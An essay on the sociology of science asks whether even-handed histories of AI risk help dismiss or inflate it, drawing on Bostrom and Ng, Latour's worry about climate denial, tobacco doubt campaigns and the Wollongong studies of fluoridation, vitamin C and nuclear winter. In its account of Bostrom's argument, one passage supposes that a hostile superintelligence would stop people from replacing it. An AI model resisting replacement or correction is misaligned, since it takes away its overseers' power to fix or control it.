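# Whether even-handed histories of AI risk lend cover to dismissal or to alarm

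## What is an even-handed history of AI risk?

AI risk is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Alan Turing suggested a version of it in 1951, and people have argued since then about whether it is a serious warning or a science-fiction plot. A historian of this argument must explain why some people worry and others don't. A one-sided (or asymmetric) history explains one camp's belief by the evidence and the other camp's by something less flattering, such as money, fear, faith or error. An even-handed (or symmetric) history explains both camps' beliefs by the same kinds of cause, whichever camp the historian thinks is right.

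Sociologists of science worked out the rules for even-handed history in the 1970s, and many historians of science adopted them. Scholars in the field have argued about the rules' effects ever since. Bruno Latour, one of the field's best-known figures, worried in a 2004 essay that such work had given arguments to people who deny climate change.

### Bloor's four rules

David Bloor, a philosopher of science at the University of Edinburgh, set out the rules in his 1976 book *Knowledge and Social Imagery* and called them the Strong Programme. He was reacting against an older approach that Scott, Richards and Martin (1990) describe in *Captives of Controversy* as a "sociology of scientific error". Social scientists who take this approach accept the leading scientists' verdict on the facts and then explain why the losing side won't give up. The philosopher Larry Laudan turned it into an explicit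 rule that sociology may explain a belief only where the belief's rational merits cannot. Freedman (2005) quotes the rule in *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*.

Research on water fluoridation is a good example. Brian Martin, who co-wrote *Captives of Controversy*, reviewed dozens of earlier studies of people who opposed adding fluoride to drinking water. In almost all of them, the researchers took it for granted that fluoridation was scientifically correct and said little or nothing about the evidence. They asked whether opponents were older, less educated, more conservative, alienated or confused. On this view, support for fluoridation needed no explanation because supporters had the facts right.

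Bloor's rules close off that shortcut. In plain words:

1. Causality: find out what brings people to hold a belief.
2. Impartiality: do this for true beliefs as well as false ones, and for rational beliefs as well as irrational ones.
3. Symmetry: use the same types of cause for both.
4. Reflexivity: apply the rules to sociology too. A historian who asks who funds a worried philosopher must put up with the same question about the historian's own grants.

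Impartiality and symmetry are easy to confuse. Galileo was right about mountains on the moon and wrong about comets. A historian could satisfy impartiality by attributing the first opinion to careful observation and the second to vanity. Symmetry requires the historian to consider both kinds of explanation for both opinions. Vanity could also have led Galileo to the moon's mountains, and observation could have misled him about comets.

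Evidence therefore still counts as a cause of what scientists believe. Critics took the sociologists to mean that society determines those beliefs and the world has no effect on them. Bloor called this a "completely indefensible reading" of his programme in *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007). Freedman agrees with him on this point, but she wants to scrap the symmetry rule because she thinks weighing evidence and ignoring it are too different to count as the same type of cause.

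### Same explanations, equal space, equal credibility

People use "even-handed" to mean at least three different things. Bloor's rule requires only one of them, which is using the same kinds of explanation for both sides.

*Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), by Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer, is a well-known symmetric history of the seventeenth-century dispute between Robert Boyle and Thomas Hobbes. Boyle thought his air-pump experiments could establish facts about nature, and Hobbes disagreed. Shapin and Schaffer look for the reasons and circumstances behind both positions. A reader can still believe in air pressure after finishing the book. Shapin and Schaffer could also have given Boyle ten times as many pages and still followed Bloor's rule, because the number of pages depends on things like who left more papers behind.

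Editors and broadcasters may follow a rule of equal space, such as giving each side the same number of minutes. This rule can mislead, because giving a lone dissenter half a programme suggests that opinion is evenly split when it isn't. Journalism researchers call this false balance.

Most of the trouble has come from reading even-handedness as equal credibility, the view that both sides have an equally good claim to belief. Bloor told Briatte that this was a "fantasy construction" of his critics, who had mistaken a call for "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs for a claim of equal validity. He added that nobody can state the symmetry rule without first dividing beliefs into true and false. In a 1982 essay quoted by Future Based, he and his colleague Barry Barnes wrote more carefully that beliefs are on a par "with respect to the causes of their credibility". Two beliefs can owe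 their standing to the same sorts of cause, such as trusted teachers, persuasive experiments or a convenient fit with someone's career, and one can still deserve far more trust.

Bloor's denial doesn't fully settle the matter, because he is also a relativist. Freedman reports that Bloor and Barnes hold that no standard is "really rational" beyond what some community accepts as rational. A historian can use the symmetry rule without accepting relativism. Scott and colleagues present symmetry only as a method, in which the analyst may well believe there is a truth underlying the controversy but sets it aside while studying how people came to their views.

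### True and warranted

Another reason for historians to set the truth aside is that the people they study didn't know it. Fuller (2022), in *Symmetry in World-Historic Perspective*, describes how historians who follow Bloor refuse to use knowledge that people at the time couldn't have had, especially knowledge of whose beliefs later won out.

Hindsight blurs the difference between a claim that was true and a claim that was warranted. A claim is warranted if the evidence available when someone made it supported it well, whatever happened afterwards. A warning can therefore be true or false, and in either case warranted or unwarranted.

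| | Events later bore the warning out | Events did not bear it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Warranted when made** | A surveyor finds badly rusted supports under a balcony and tells the owner to keep people off it. It collapses that winter. | A surveyor finds the same rust under the balcony next door and gives the same warning. It holds for thirty years. |
| **Not warranted when made** | A tenant dreams that a balcony will fall and tells the neighbours. It falls. | A tenant dreams that a balcony will fall and tells the neighbours. It is still there when the tenant moves out. |

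The surveyor had the same evidence both times. Anyone who judged by results alone would sack the surveyor after the second balcony and start consulting the dreamer. Results are an especially poor guide when a warning concerns a probability. If rust like that brings down one balcony in ten, the surveyor is right to warn the owner every time, even though nine out of ten warnings will look foolish. A balcony may also stay up because the owner heeded the warning and replaced the supports.

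Reassurances sort in the same way. "That balcony is fine" can be a sound judgement from a good inspection and still turn out wrong.

A symmetric historian ignores the columns of this table, but it is harder to decide whether to ignore the rows as well. Bloor's version of symmetry covers rational and irrational beliefs as well as true and false ones, so a strict follower would explain a well-supported warning and a baseless one by the same types of cause. A historian with a looser version could avoid hindsight and still ask how good the evidence was at the time.

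### One dispute, told three ways

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that a machine that surpassed people in general intelligence could become very powerful, that controlling it looks quite difficult, and that humanity would probably get only one chance to do so, because a hostile superintelligence would stop anyone from replacing it. He thought it "somewhat likely" that someone would build a superintelligent machine this century. He also said that his argument did not depend on a big breakthrough being near, and that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong". He was arguing against what he called the null hypothesis, the view that people can safely or reasonably ignore the prospect for now.

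In early 2015, Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He told an interviewer in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said either might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that he made the comparison again at a conference a year later.

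Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), a single magazine profile of Bostrom, contains most of what a partisan needs to slant the history of AI risk toward either dismissal or alarm.

The story can be told as one of foresight against complacency. A philosopher saw a danger that the industry preferred to ignore. Stephen Hawking echoed the warning, and admirers compared the philosopher's book to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 attack on the careless use of pesticides. The chief scientist of a company that sold AI replied with a joke about Mars. He cited clumsy machine translation as evidence of how far computers lagged behind people, but within a few years it was good enough for everyday use.

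This account adds a commercial motive for Ng and knowledge that nobody had in 2015. The comparison with Carson also implies a verdict, since readers know that she was largely right. The account omits Ng's reasons and Bostrom's own stake in the debate. Bostrom ran an institute that studied such dangers and had founded it with money from James Martin, a futurist and technology millionaire.

The history can be told as science fiction against sober engineering. In that version, a Swedish graduate student in the 1990s joined an internet discussion group whose members hoped to abolish death and perhaps upload their minds into computers. Some twenty years later he wrote a best-seller about a machine that could end humanity, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it. People who built AI for a living were less impressed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke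 of a "Frankenstein complex", and Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, said the whole conversation was "really about religion". Ng, who knew what the software could do, saw no path from that to catastrophe.

This account explains Bostrom's view by his biography and Ng's by his knowledge, which is the sociology of error again. It leaves out Bostrom's argument, his hedges, and his dislike of science fiction, which fits the account poorly. Its division between dreamers and builders also works only by omitting Demis Hassabis, who founded the AI company DeepMind and, according to Splinter, made an AI ethics board a condition of selling it to Google.

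Nearly every fact in these two versions is accurate. The slant comes from whose belief gets a cause and whose gets a reason.

An even-handed history looks at both the backgrounds and the arguments of people on each side. Bostrom, for example, trained in analytic philosophy and wrote his doctoral thesis on a probabilistic argument about how long humanity will last. He had spent years among people who took superintelligence seriously, mostly because they wanted it. His case rests on general reasoning about what a more intelligent agent could do, with comparisons such as people's power over gorillas, so the poor performance of the machines of 2014 did little to weaken it.

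Ng concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms because translation systems, trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, still translated worse than people. In a Quora answer, which HuffPost reprinted as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he noted that nearly all the economic value of current methods still depended on labelled data, and he worried that leaders were spending resources on "a phantom" while automation threatened jobs. His circumstances are also relevant. His employer's business was AI, and he told Stanford News, in *Stanford's Robot Makers*, that a school internship full of photocopying had helped lead him to his career. He saw the power of AI as "automation on steroids".

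Told this way, the quarrel looks narrower. Bostrom wrote that nobody could predict the arrival of superintelligence with any precision. Ng guessed that it was centuries away, but he also wrote of the hoped-for breakthrough that "none of us can predict when there will be one". They disagree largely about whether anyone can do useful work on the problem before the technology exists, and each chose a parable that settles this in his own favour. A commenter in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (the letters stand for "unfriendly AI") pointed out that Ng had picked a problem that really would be absurd to work on today. Bostrom opens his book with sparrows who go looking for an owl's egg before anyone has learned to tame owls, an equally obvious mistake. But the fable also partly supports Ng, because the few sparrows who stay behind to study taming find it exceedingly difficult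 without an owl to practise on.

The symmetric version also has a gap, since it includes no verdict on whether Bostrom's warning or Ng's reassurance was warranted. A reader who wants a verdict may conclude that the two were equally warranted.

That gap matters because the dispute is still going on. An even-handed history may weaken warranted warnings by describing what gave rise to the worry, such as a discussion group or a rich donor, which readers can then use to dismiss it without weighing the reasons for it. It may lend credit to unwarranted warnings by treating them as serious positions with reasons behind them. Or it may be what honest history requires, whichever camp benefits.

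Waiting for more evidence won't settle which answer is right. Progress since 2015 is evidence against Ng's guess of centuries, but it doesn't show that more capable machines will cause a catastrophe. That question remains unsettled, so historians can't yet sort these beliefs by outcome. No historians would survive to do so if the worst of Bostrom's fears came true, and his "this century" has more than seventy years left.

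## What did Latour fear, and did scholars help climate denial?

In March 2003 Bruno Latour read a *New York Times* editorial about a leaked memo in which Frank Luntz, a Republican strategist, advised his party on how to talk about the environment. Luntz admitted that the scientific debate on global warming was "closing against us", but voters didn't know that yet. He expected their views to change once they thought the science was settled, so he told Republicans to keep making "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue".

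Latour thought this sounded uncomfortably like his own work. He was a constructivist in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make scientific knowledge and technology. Constructivists hold that scientists establish facts through social and material work, which researchers can trace through instruments, grants and disputes. He gave a lecture about his worry at Stanford that April and published it the following year as *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (Latour 2004), which asks whether people like him had armed people like Luntz.

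### Latour's argument

Latour had spent years showing how uncertain facts are while scientists are still making them. He writes that he hadn't "exactly" aimed to fool the public about a settled question, then adds "or did I?" He would like to believe he was freeing people from facts that others had declared natural too early. But he suspects that people now distrust good facts as if they were ideology, whereas the danger used to be that they trusted ideology presented as fact. Doctoral students were still learning that nobody has unbiased access to the truth, while "dangerous extremists" used what he calls the very same argument against evidence that could save lives. He wonders why it pains him so much to say flatly that global warming is real.

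He then turns to conspiracy theories. A neighbour in his village in central France thought him naive for believing that terrorists had attacked the United States in 2001, because to the neighbour it was obviously the Mossad and the CIA. Latour likens this neighbour to a student who has read the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu too quickly. Both disbelieve whatever people say about their own motives, then explain events by powerful hidden agents, which are society or capitalism for the student and a gang of plotters for the neighbour. Latour calls conspiracy theories an absurd deformation of academic critique, and compares them to weapons smuggled over a border with the maker's stamp still on them.

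Latour says he doesn't want to "reverse course" or give up constructivism, though all this sounds like the start of a recantation. He compares himself to an officer who checks from time to time whether the army's equipment still suits the enemy it faces.

The mistake Latour does admit to is narrower. He had thought that the only way to criticise a fact was to move away from it, towards the conditions that made it possible, and he now wants to get closer to it. A "matter of fact", in his terms, is a bare, finished thing that one can use against an opponent. A "matter of concern" is the same thing together with everyone and everything that keeps it in existence. One of his examples is the space shuttle *Columbia*, which hardly anyone thought about until it broke up over the United States in February 2003. Then thousands of people searched for debris, investigators laid the pieces out in a hall,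 and it became obvious how many institutions, controls and techniques a working shuttle needs.

Latour lists global warming among such matters of concern but doesn't work through the case. Presumably a historian would show readers the instruments, models and review panels behind the claim so that they could see why it holds up. Latour concludes that if something is constructed, it is fragile and needs care. He also admits that he and his colleagues had tried for years to add reality to scientific objects but always seemed to take some away, and he compares this to a clumsy waiter setting plates on a slanted table.

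### What Latour had to go on

Latour said he had "not exactly facts" but "nagging doubts" and telltale signs. He doesn't name any climate denier who had read a book from his field. His main example is Luntz, who didn't use the constructivist argument.

Halperin (2013), in *Before Rubio, Before Luntz*, quotes more of the passage, including Luntz's advice that Republicans should defer to scientists, which a constructivist would be unlikely to recommend. Luntz also wanted the party to replace "global warming" with "climate change", according to CorpWatch's *Memo Exposes Bush's New Greenwash Strategy*, and his model answer on arsenic in drinking water appealed to "sound science". He was advising the party as a pollster, and his advice works only on voters who respect science.

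In *STS, Post-truth, and the Rediscovery of Bullshit*, Bennett Holman (2020) considers the whole memo and reads it more charitably. On this reading, Luntz believed that Republicans had the better arguments but were losing because they answered emotional attacks with logic and statistics. He also believed that regulation would have known costs, many of which would fall on the poor and the elderly, and that the science was too uncertain to justify them. Holman allows that Luntz may still have been promoting ignorance. That seems likely, since Luntz knew which way the debate was going and treated voters' ignorance of it as an asset. On either reading, Luntz argued that the science was incomplete and did not rely on the idea that scientists construct facts.

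Latour isn't attacking Bloor's symmetry rule either. Much of the essay attacks a double standard among academic critics. When critics dislike something, such as religion, they say that believers are only projecting their wishes onto it. They then explain the believers' behaviour by something the critics do accept, such as economics or genetics, without asking how anyone established it. They never treat the things they love in either way. Bloor wrote the symmetry rule to stop historians from applying a similar double standard.

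The two men still disagree about social explanation. Bloor wants historians to look for social causes of every belief, including true ones. Latour thinks social explanations of scientific facts fail, and he denies that his field ever produced one that worked. His warning therefore applies to some even-handed histories more than others. A history of AI risk that put every belief down to funding and ambition would be symmetric, but it would also offer the kind of explanation he complains about. His warning would apply much less to a history that gave Bostrom's reasoning and Ng's experience with translation software alongside their circumstances.

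### Did scholars cause climate denial?

People who blame STS for climate denial may mean that scholars caused it, that they supplied its tools, or that they weakened the defence against it. The first is the easiest to test, because the doubt campaigns began before the scholarship.

In 1950 medical researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. At the end of 1953 the heads of the big American tobacco companies asked John W. Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, for help. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which let them pay for research, amplify the scientists who doubted the link with disease, and reassure smokers that the question was still open. *From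 the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes* follows the campaign through the first industry-sponsored book in 1960 to the covert funding of social scientists by the 1970s.

When the executives hired Hill, Bloor was still at school. He published his four rules in 1976, and Latour's first book on laboratory life came out in 1979.

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the method from tobacco to climate in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). Some of the same people used it in both disputes. Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had advised the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds on medical research, helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which later disputed the evidence on global warming. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* likewise describes the tobacco campaign as a playbook that others adopted. The method requires no theory of knowledge, only money, a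 few credentialed dissenters and an audience that can't tell how few they are.

The campaigners could still have borrowed from STS later, but the surviving documents suggest otherwise. The tobacco industry drafted a resource book for its allies, *Bad Science* (1993), whose opening messages are that people manipulate science for political ends and that policy must rest on "sound science", not emotion. A House Republican fact sheet from the early 2000s, *Myths & Facts*, denies that there is a consensus on climate, citing as its authority Richard Lindzen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had helped write the National Academy of Sciences report in question. In *We Have Never Been Anti-Science* (2020), Michael Lynch, an STS scholar at Cornell, writes that leading climate sceptics also display their scientific credentials and claim to be the more sober scientists. He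 calls the outlook of the best-known campaigners against "junk science" "roughly Popperian", after Karl Popper, the philosopher who wanted to separate real science from pseudoscience.

American business had its own, even older reasons for attacking official science. *No funeral bells* (Jasanoff and Simmet, 2017) begins with the New Deal of the 1930s, when companies worried about the monopoly on information held by the federal government's many new expert agencies. Business lobbying led to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which let people challenge agencies in court, and interests of every kind used it to contest official facts. Industry complaints about "bad" and "junk" science grew with the health and environmental laws of the 1970s. Sheila Jasanoff is a leading figure in STS and has a stake in clearing the field of blame, but anyone can check the dates.

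*Science Studies and its Mea Culpas*, an essay that accompanied a radio documentary series, sets a reasonable test for causation, which is whether a political movement refers to STS scholars in its own literature or campaigns. It finds no such references and notes that specialists on the resurgent right don't mention the connection either. The exceptions it finds are scholars who directly helped an interested party, such as Peter Berger, who took tobacco money, and Steve Fuller, who defended creationists in court.

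This isn't a thorough search, and the essay calls for much more robust research. It doesn't include a count of how often climate deniers cite STS, and none of the scholars in this dispute made one. A count might miss some of the influence anyway, because a lobbyist can pick up an attitude in a college seminar and forget the readings. STS may have added a little to climate denial in this way, though nobody has shown that it did, and it can't have started a campaign that began more than twenty years before Bloor's book.

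### Did scholars supply the tools?

The claim about tools set off a quarrel inside the field after the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election in 2016, the year Oxford Dictionaries chose "post-truth" as its word of the year. The dictionary defined it as a situation where facts shape public opinion less than emotion and personal belief do. Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, told his colleagues to claim post-truth as their own, arguing that it was only the symmetry principle applied to everything. In *What are You Playing At?*, Fuller (2017) endorses the post-truth idea that science is a game and says it has been a core tenet of STS from the start.

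Sergio Sismondo, who edited the journal *Social Studies of Science*, rejected this view. In *Post-truth?*, Sismondo (2017) concedes that STS scholars like to say of any fact that "it could be otherwise", but argues that they very rarely mean it could *easily* be otherwise. Their case studies show that knowledge takes infrastructure, effort, ingenuity and ways of checking, none of which a Twitter account provides. He traces climate doubt to industry. His examples include Scott Pruitt, Trump's choice to run the Environmental Protection Agency, who said there wasn't yet enough evidence that human activity was changing the climate. As attorney general of Oklahoma, Pruitt had sent the agency letters that an energy company's lawyers had written for him.

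Collins, Evans and Weinel, at Cardiff University, thought Sismondo was rewriting history. Their *STS as science or politics?* (2017) argues that the logic of symmetry "invites exactly the scepticism about experts" that now dominates politics. Before the 1970s, scholars thought that scientific truth came from scientific work alone. Later scholars showed that political work went into it too, which made room for every kind of politics, including the radical right. Collins and colleagues say that much of what STS taught was consistent with post-truth, whatever its authors intended, but they don't claim that it had any effect. They also reject Sismondo's test of effort, because propaganda takes hard work too.

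Holman gives a better example of that effort than any in the exchange. From the 1940s onwards, American conservatives built up a critique of mainstream journalism, arguing that its objectivity was a mask for ideology. In 1971 Edith Efron published an analysis of hundreds of hours of network news, which she had coded to show how producers built stories to fit a liberal narrative. With a different subject and different politics, it could pass for a study in STS. The conservatives then spent decades and a good deal of money on their own news organisations. This history contradicts Sismondo's contrast between patient construction and careless tweeting. But Holman finds no direct influence between the media critics and STS, which counts against the claim about tools, since the conservatives had made their own.

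Lynch (2017), in *STS, symmetry and post-truth*, calls it "the height of hubris" to credit STS with the rhetoric of manufactured controversies. He asks whether any causal chain leads from STS to the tactics of climate sceptics, and clearly doubts it. He also thinks Collins and Fuller have overlooked Bloor's rule, which lets historians keep their own view of who is right. If scholars have turned symmetry into a way of disparaging established science, he replies, "a misunderstanding runs through the field".

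Both sides have a point, because Lynch describes the rule and Collins and colleagues describe how people used it. But the rule is poorly suited to a doubt campaign. *Bad Science* attributes its opponents' conclusions to politics and its own to objective review, and climate sceptics who blame groupthink for the consensus do the same. These accounts are one-sided, like the two slanted versions of Bostrom and Ng. They repeat the old sociology of error, but treat the consensus as the error. A symmetric study would also have to examine who paid the sceptics.

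A campaigner could use just the social half of a symmetric study. *Science Studies and its Mea Culpas* imagines a careful account of the grants, journals, hiring committees and professional habits that shape climate research. Every detail might be correct, and a reader could still conclude that social pressure had produced the consensus, because the account left out the climate. The essay finds no movement that has used an argument of this quality. It does find crude suspicion, such as the claim that vaccines must be a sham because greedy companies pay for them. The essay is inconsistent about whether this counts as a link to STS, since its introduction denies even a weak link and its conclusion allows "some evidence" for one.

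Climate deniers' crude suspicion of experts is weak evidence that scholars supplied them with anything, because people were asking who had paid the expert long before there were sociologists of science. Some arguments in science and technology studies (STS) do resemble some denialist ones, but nobody has produced a case in which climate deniers took an argument from the field and used it.

### Did scholars weaken the defence?

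The charge that scholars weakened the defence is older than Latour's essay. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal got a parody of constructivist writing past the editors of the journal *Social Text*. Sokal, who was on the left, worried that relativism would leave it unable to answer the right. *Science Studies and its Mea Culpas* argues that STS did not cause post-truth politics but largely agrees with Sokal about this risk.

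Some of the best evidence comes from people inside the field. Latour found it hard to say that warming was a fact. Collins and colleagues ask why, if science is just another form of politics, STS scholars are horrified when oil companies pay for a counterfeit controversy. The horror makes sense only if the scholars already believe some ways of settling a question are better than others. Collins and colleagues think the field has reported the failures of science in detail and now has to say what it means for science to succeed, as Collins and Evans had tried to do in their research on expertise.

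Holman argues more bluntly that an acceptable theory of knowledge should be able to exclude as a source anyone who repeatedly shows no regard for the truth, and thinks STS lacks the means to do so. Part of this case rests on a mistake, because Holman quotes Barnes and Bloor's sentence about credibility without the words "the causes of" and so misreads a rule about explanation as a claim that every belief deserves equal trust.

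Holman's remedy is closer to Bloor's rule than this makes it sound. It keeps scepticism and symmetry as stages of an inquiry, then lets the scholar give each belief "only the credibility it is due". Holman grants in a footnote that this wouldn't break symmetry if the rule requires only that beliefs be explained by the same types of cause, which is all Bloor asks.

Latour himself is harder to defend. *The contradictions and dangers of Bruno Latour's conception of climate science* (Stamenkovic, 2019) examines the books on climate that Latour published in 2015 and 2017. In them Latour accepts that people are warming the planet and attacks those who deny it. He also writes that "objective" can only mean robust enough to resist objections, and he urges climate scientists to admit that they have a politics. Stamenkovic replies that a denier with enough allies can resist objections too. If the scientists'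 authority is wholly political, a reader has no factual reason to side with them. But Latour said he felt better armed than before to help researchers against the deniers, because scientists who pretend to have no point of view are easy to embarrass.

Stamenkovic draws these harms from the content of Latour's books and doesn't show that any reader gave up on climate policy because of them. The rest of the case gives good reason to think that some STS scholars had trouble defending facts they believed in, but it doesn't show that this affected the public argument, where climate scientists and reporters could speak for themselves. Historians also gave them some help. Oreskes and Conway did as much as anyone to expose the doubt campaigns, and Lynch argues that symmetric research can show how the institutes and journals on each side keep a dispute alive. Scholars are still arguing about all of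 this, and *Post-truth, Anti-science, and the Science Wars* (2026) asks whether STS needs to redefine its agenda.

The climate case applies only partly to AI risk. By the time Luntz wrote his memo, most scientists thought that human pollution was the main cause of global warming, so a historian who refused to say so was leaving out something known. Nobody knows in the same way whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, so a historian who declines to say may simply be reporting the state of knowledge. But that doesn't excuse silence about the quality of the arguments, because a historian can now try to judge how well the evidence of 2014 supported Bostrom's warning or Ng's reassurance.

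## Who makes use of an even-handed study while a dispute is live?

No one has documented a climate denier borrowing an argument from science and technology studies (STS), but partisans in some smaller disputes did use even-handed studies, and the researchers recorded who they were. Pam Scott, Evelleen Richards and Brian Martin, at the University of Wollongong in Australia, had each set out to study a public argument about science without taking sides. When they compared their experiences in *Captives of Controversy*, they found that in each dispute the side with less scientific backing had welcomed the researcher and the side with more had not.

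### Three disputes

Scott studied the Australian Animal Health Laboratory, which the government built to diagnose foreign livestock diseases. In 1981 farmers learned that CSIRO, the national research organisation, had permission to bring live foot-and-mouth virus into it. An outbreak would have immediately closed Australia's export markets for meat and livestock. The laboratory's supporters called the farmers irrational and emotional. Its opponents, who included some scientists, accused CSIRO of empire-building.

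Scott knew almost nothing about the subject when she began and had no stake in the outcome. Her first useful contact was an insider who opposed the laboratory and told her which documents to ask for. CSIRO's executives let her see their files on condition that she clear anything she wrote with them. Following Bloor's rule, she looked for values and politics behind CSIRO's decisions as well as behind the farmers' objections. Opponents of the laboratory called the result scholarly, passed copies around and invited her to address farmers' groups. Supporters said she had decided on her conclusion in advance, and one called a paper of hers a "mischievous beat-up" (Australian slang for a trumped-up story).

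Martin studied the fluoridation debate. A colleague who was a prominent critic of fluoridation had introduced him to the issue, but Martin kept drinking fluoridated water. He wrote to 51 people outside Australia who had taken part in the debate, and 36 replied, at similar rates on both sides. Some opponents then kept sending him articles, names and comments, but no supporters did. The difference between the two sides grew when he asked people to read his drafts.

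| | Supporters of fluoridation | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Leading figures Martin interviewed in Australia | 11 | 6 |
| Interviewees who commented on his draft paper | 0 | 5 |
| People he asked to read his book manuscript | 12 | 3 |
| People who commented on the manuscript | 4 | 3 |

Two supporters did answer the draft paper. One wanted nothing to do with it, and the other asked Martin to leave his name out, even from the list of interviewees. Martin's reputation was part of the reason. One of the two, Elsdon Storey of the University of Melbourne, had told Martin an hour into their interview that he already knew what Martin would conclude, because he had seen a report of a talk in which Martin discussed the suppression of scientists who opposed fluoridation.

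Opponents circulated Martin's papers once they were in print, though several also criticised them. The most common complaint from both sides was that he had given too little credence to the science, which each side believed was overwhelmingly in its favour. Edward Groth had the same reception in the early 1970s, without using Bloor's rules. He went through the evidence on each side in detail. Opponents sent him material, supporters tried to discredit him, and he left the subject.

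Richards studied the claim that very large doses of vitamin C can control cancer. Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate, and Ewan Cameron, a Scottish surgeon, championed it. Oncologists at the Mayo Clinic ran two trials and found no benefit, and Pauling and Cameron disputed both. Richards compared how doctors had judged vitamin C with how they had judged two more orthodox treatments, an established but contentious chemotherapy drug and interferon, which was then at the height of its fame.

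She sent her first paper to both camps. Pauling called it "fine", and Cameron said he might have written it himself, which disturbed her. Charles Moertel of the Mayo Clinic admired the first part, on the social and economic forces behind the case for vitamin C. He thought the second part, which treated orthodox cancer medicine the same way, was a diatribe.

In 1984 Pauling and Cameron gave Richards an office, a photocopier and several months with their private letters. The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the Mayo trials, was too busy to see her, and the director of the National Cancer Institute sent a stand-in for an hour. Pauling later cited her in lectures on what he called the Mayo Clinic "fraud". Cameron used her work in his grant applications, and their institute came to regard her as the "official unbiased historian" of the dispute.

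Giving all this help was risky. Richards noticed that the open files exposed Pauling and Cameron more than their opponents, whose hopes and tactics stayed private. A reader might well conclude that only the vitamin C camp had hopes and tactics.

### The rule and what it means

Scott and colleagues concluded that a symmetrical study is "almost always more useful" to the side with "less scientific credibility or cognitive ...". Cognitive authority is the standing to be believed on a technical question. They added that the side with less of it is more likely to try to recruit the researcher, and the other side is more likely to react with hostility or suspicion.

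Before Scott's study, outsiders could assume that CSIRO had science on its side and that the farmers were frightened. Scott showed that both sides had reasons and motives, which made the farmers look more reasonable and CSIRO less impartial. Her independence made the study more useful to the farmers, because a neutral academic is more credible than an ally.

Scott and colleagues thought the same thing had happened to Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch, two sociologists who wrote about parapsychology, the study of psychic powers, in 1979. Collins and Pinch described the tactics of both parapsychologists and orthodox scientists, and said that whether psychic powers existed didn't matter for their purposes. Parapsychologists praised the paper and used it to support their case, while critics of parapsychology accused Collins and Pinch of selective reporting. Other sociologists blamed Collins and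 Pinch for slipping into the parapsychologists' vocabulary, but Scott and colleagues thought the difference in standing between parapsychologists and orthodox scientists would have produced the same reaction whatever words the paper used.

Many readers took the rule to mean that even-handed studies help the underdog. Malcolm Ashmore objected in 1996 that they could just as easily help the rich and powerful, and gave the example of an even-handed study of a lawsuit by dying smokers against a tobacco company. Martin (1998), in *Captivity and Commitment*, replied that the example fits the rule, which is that such studies tend to help the side with less cognitive authority. The company has more money than the smokers but less cognitive authority, because the medical experts are against it, so an even-handed study would quite likely help the company.

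Martin had already looked for a way around this problem when he and Gabriele Bammer studied repetition strain injury in Australia in the 1980s. The better-regarded experts at the time held that the condition was real and caused by work, while companies and governments wanted to limit payments to workers. Martin and Bammer hoped to write a symmetrical analysis that would help the experts' side, but decided that the companies and governments were more likely to use it.

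### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the case most like AI risk, because it also concerned a catastrophe nobody had seen that might end humanity. In 1983 five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block sunlight and chill the continents. A companion paper by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and others raised the possibility of human extinction. Critics, among them the weapons physicist Edward Teller, replied that the effect was uncertain and probably exaggerated.

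Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, argued that politics had shaped the science. The peace movement of the early 1980s had prompted the research and given it an audience, and the first papers leaned towards the worst case. For example, the scientists found that a war using only 100 megatons of explosive, a small part of the world's arsenal, could cause a nuclear winter. The calculation assumed 1,000 bombs and a vast number of burning cities, each of just the right size, but readers tended to picture 100 bombs on 100 cities. The scientists also proposed a sharp threshold above which nuclear winter would set in. This suited Sagan's campaign to cut arsenals below it, but later researchers qualified or dropped the idea. Ehrlich and his colleagues raised human extinction in their summary and conclusion without discussing it in between. Martin wondered whether people might survive in places such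 as Tasmania, which has plenty of hydropower and sheep.

Martin also looked at the critics. Some compared the smoke with volcanic dust, which absorbs much less sunlight than soot does. They had built no models of their own. Several had spent years attacking prophecies of environmental doom, and Ehrlich had spent years making them. Martin thought much of the quarrel arose from what each side believed it had to prove. Ehrlich and Sagan wanted to show that the worst could happen, whereas the critics wanted to know what was most likely.

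Martin's fairness extended to checking quotations. Russell Seitz, who called the theory politically motivated, had quoted rude remarks about it from several eminent scientists, so Martin wrote to ask them whether the quotations were accurate. Jonathan Katz confirmed his remark, Freeman Dyson denied his, Richard Feynman couldn't remember, and Victor Weisskopf offered a milder version.

Martin ended with a caution that political use of the theory wouldn't make the cold and dark any less real if they came. The caution doesn't seem to have soothed anyone. When he circulated drafts, as he recalled ten years later, a prominent critic of nuclear winter welcomed the paper and more than one proponent was hostile. He didn't name them. The proponents had greater scientific standing, with journal publications and committee endorsements, but the critics' side included the US Department of Defense. If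 the rule is right, a study by a man who sympathised with the peace movement was more useful to the Pentagon than to the theory's proponents.

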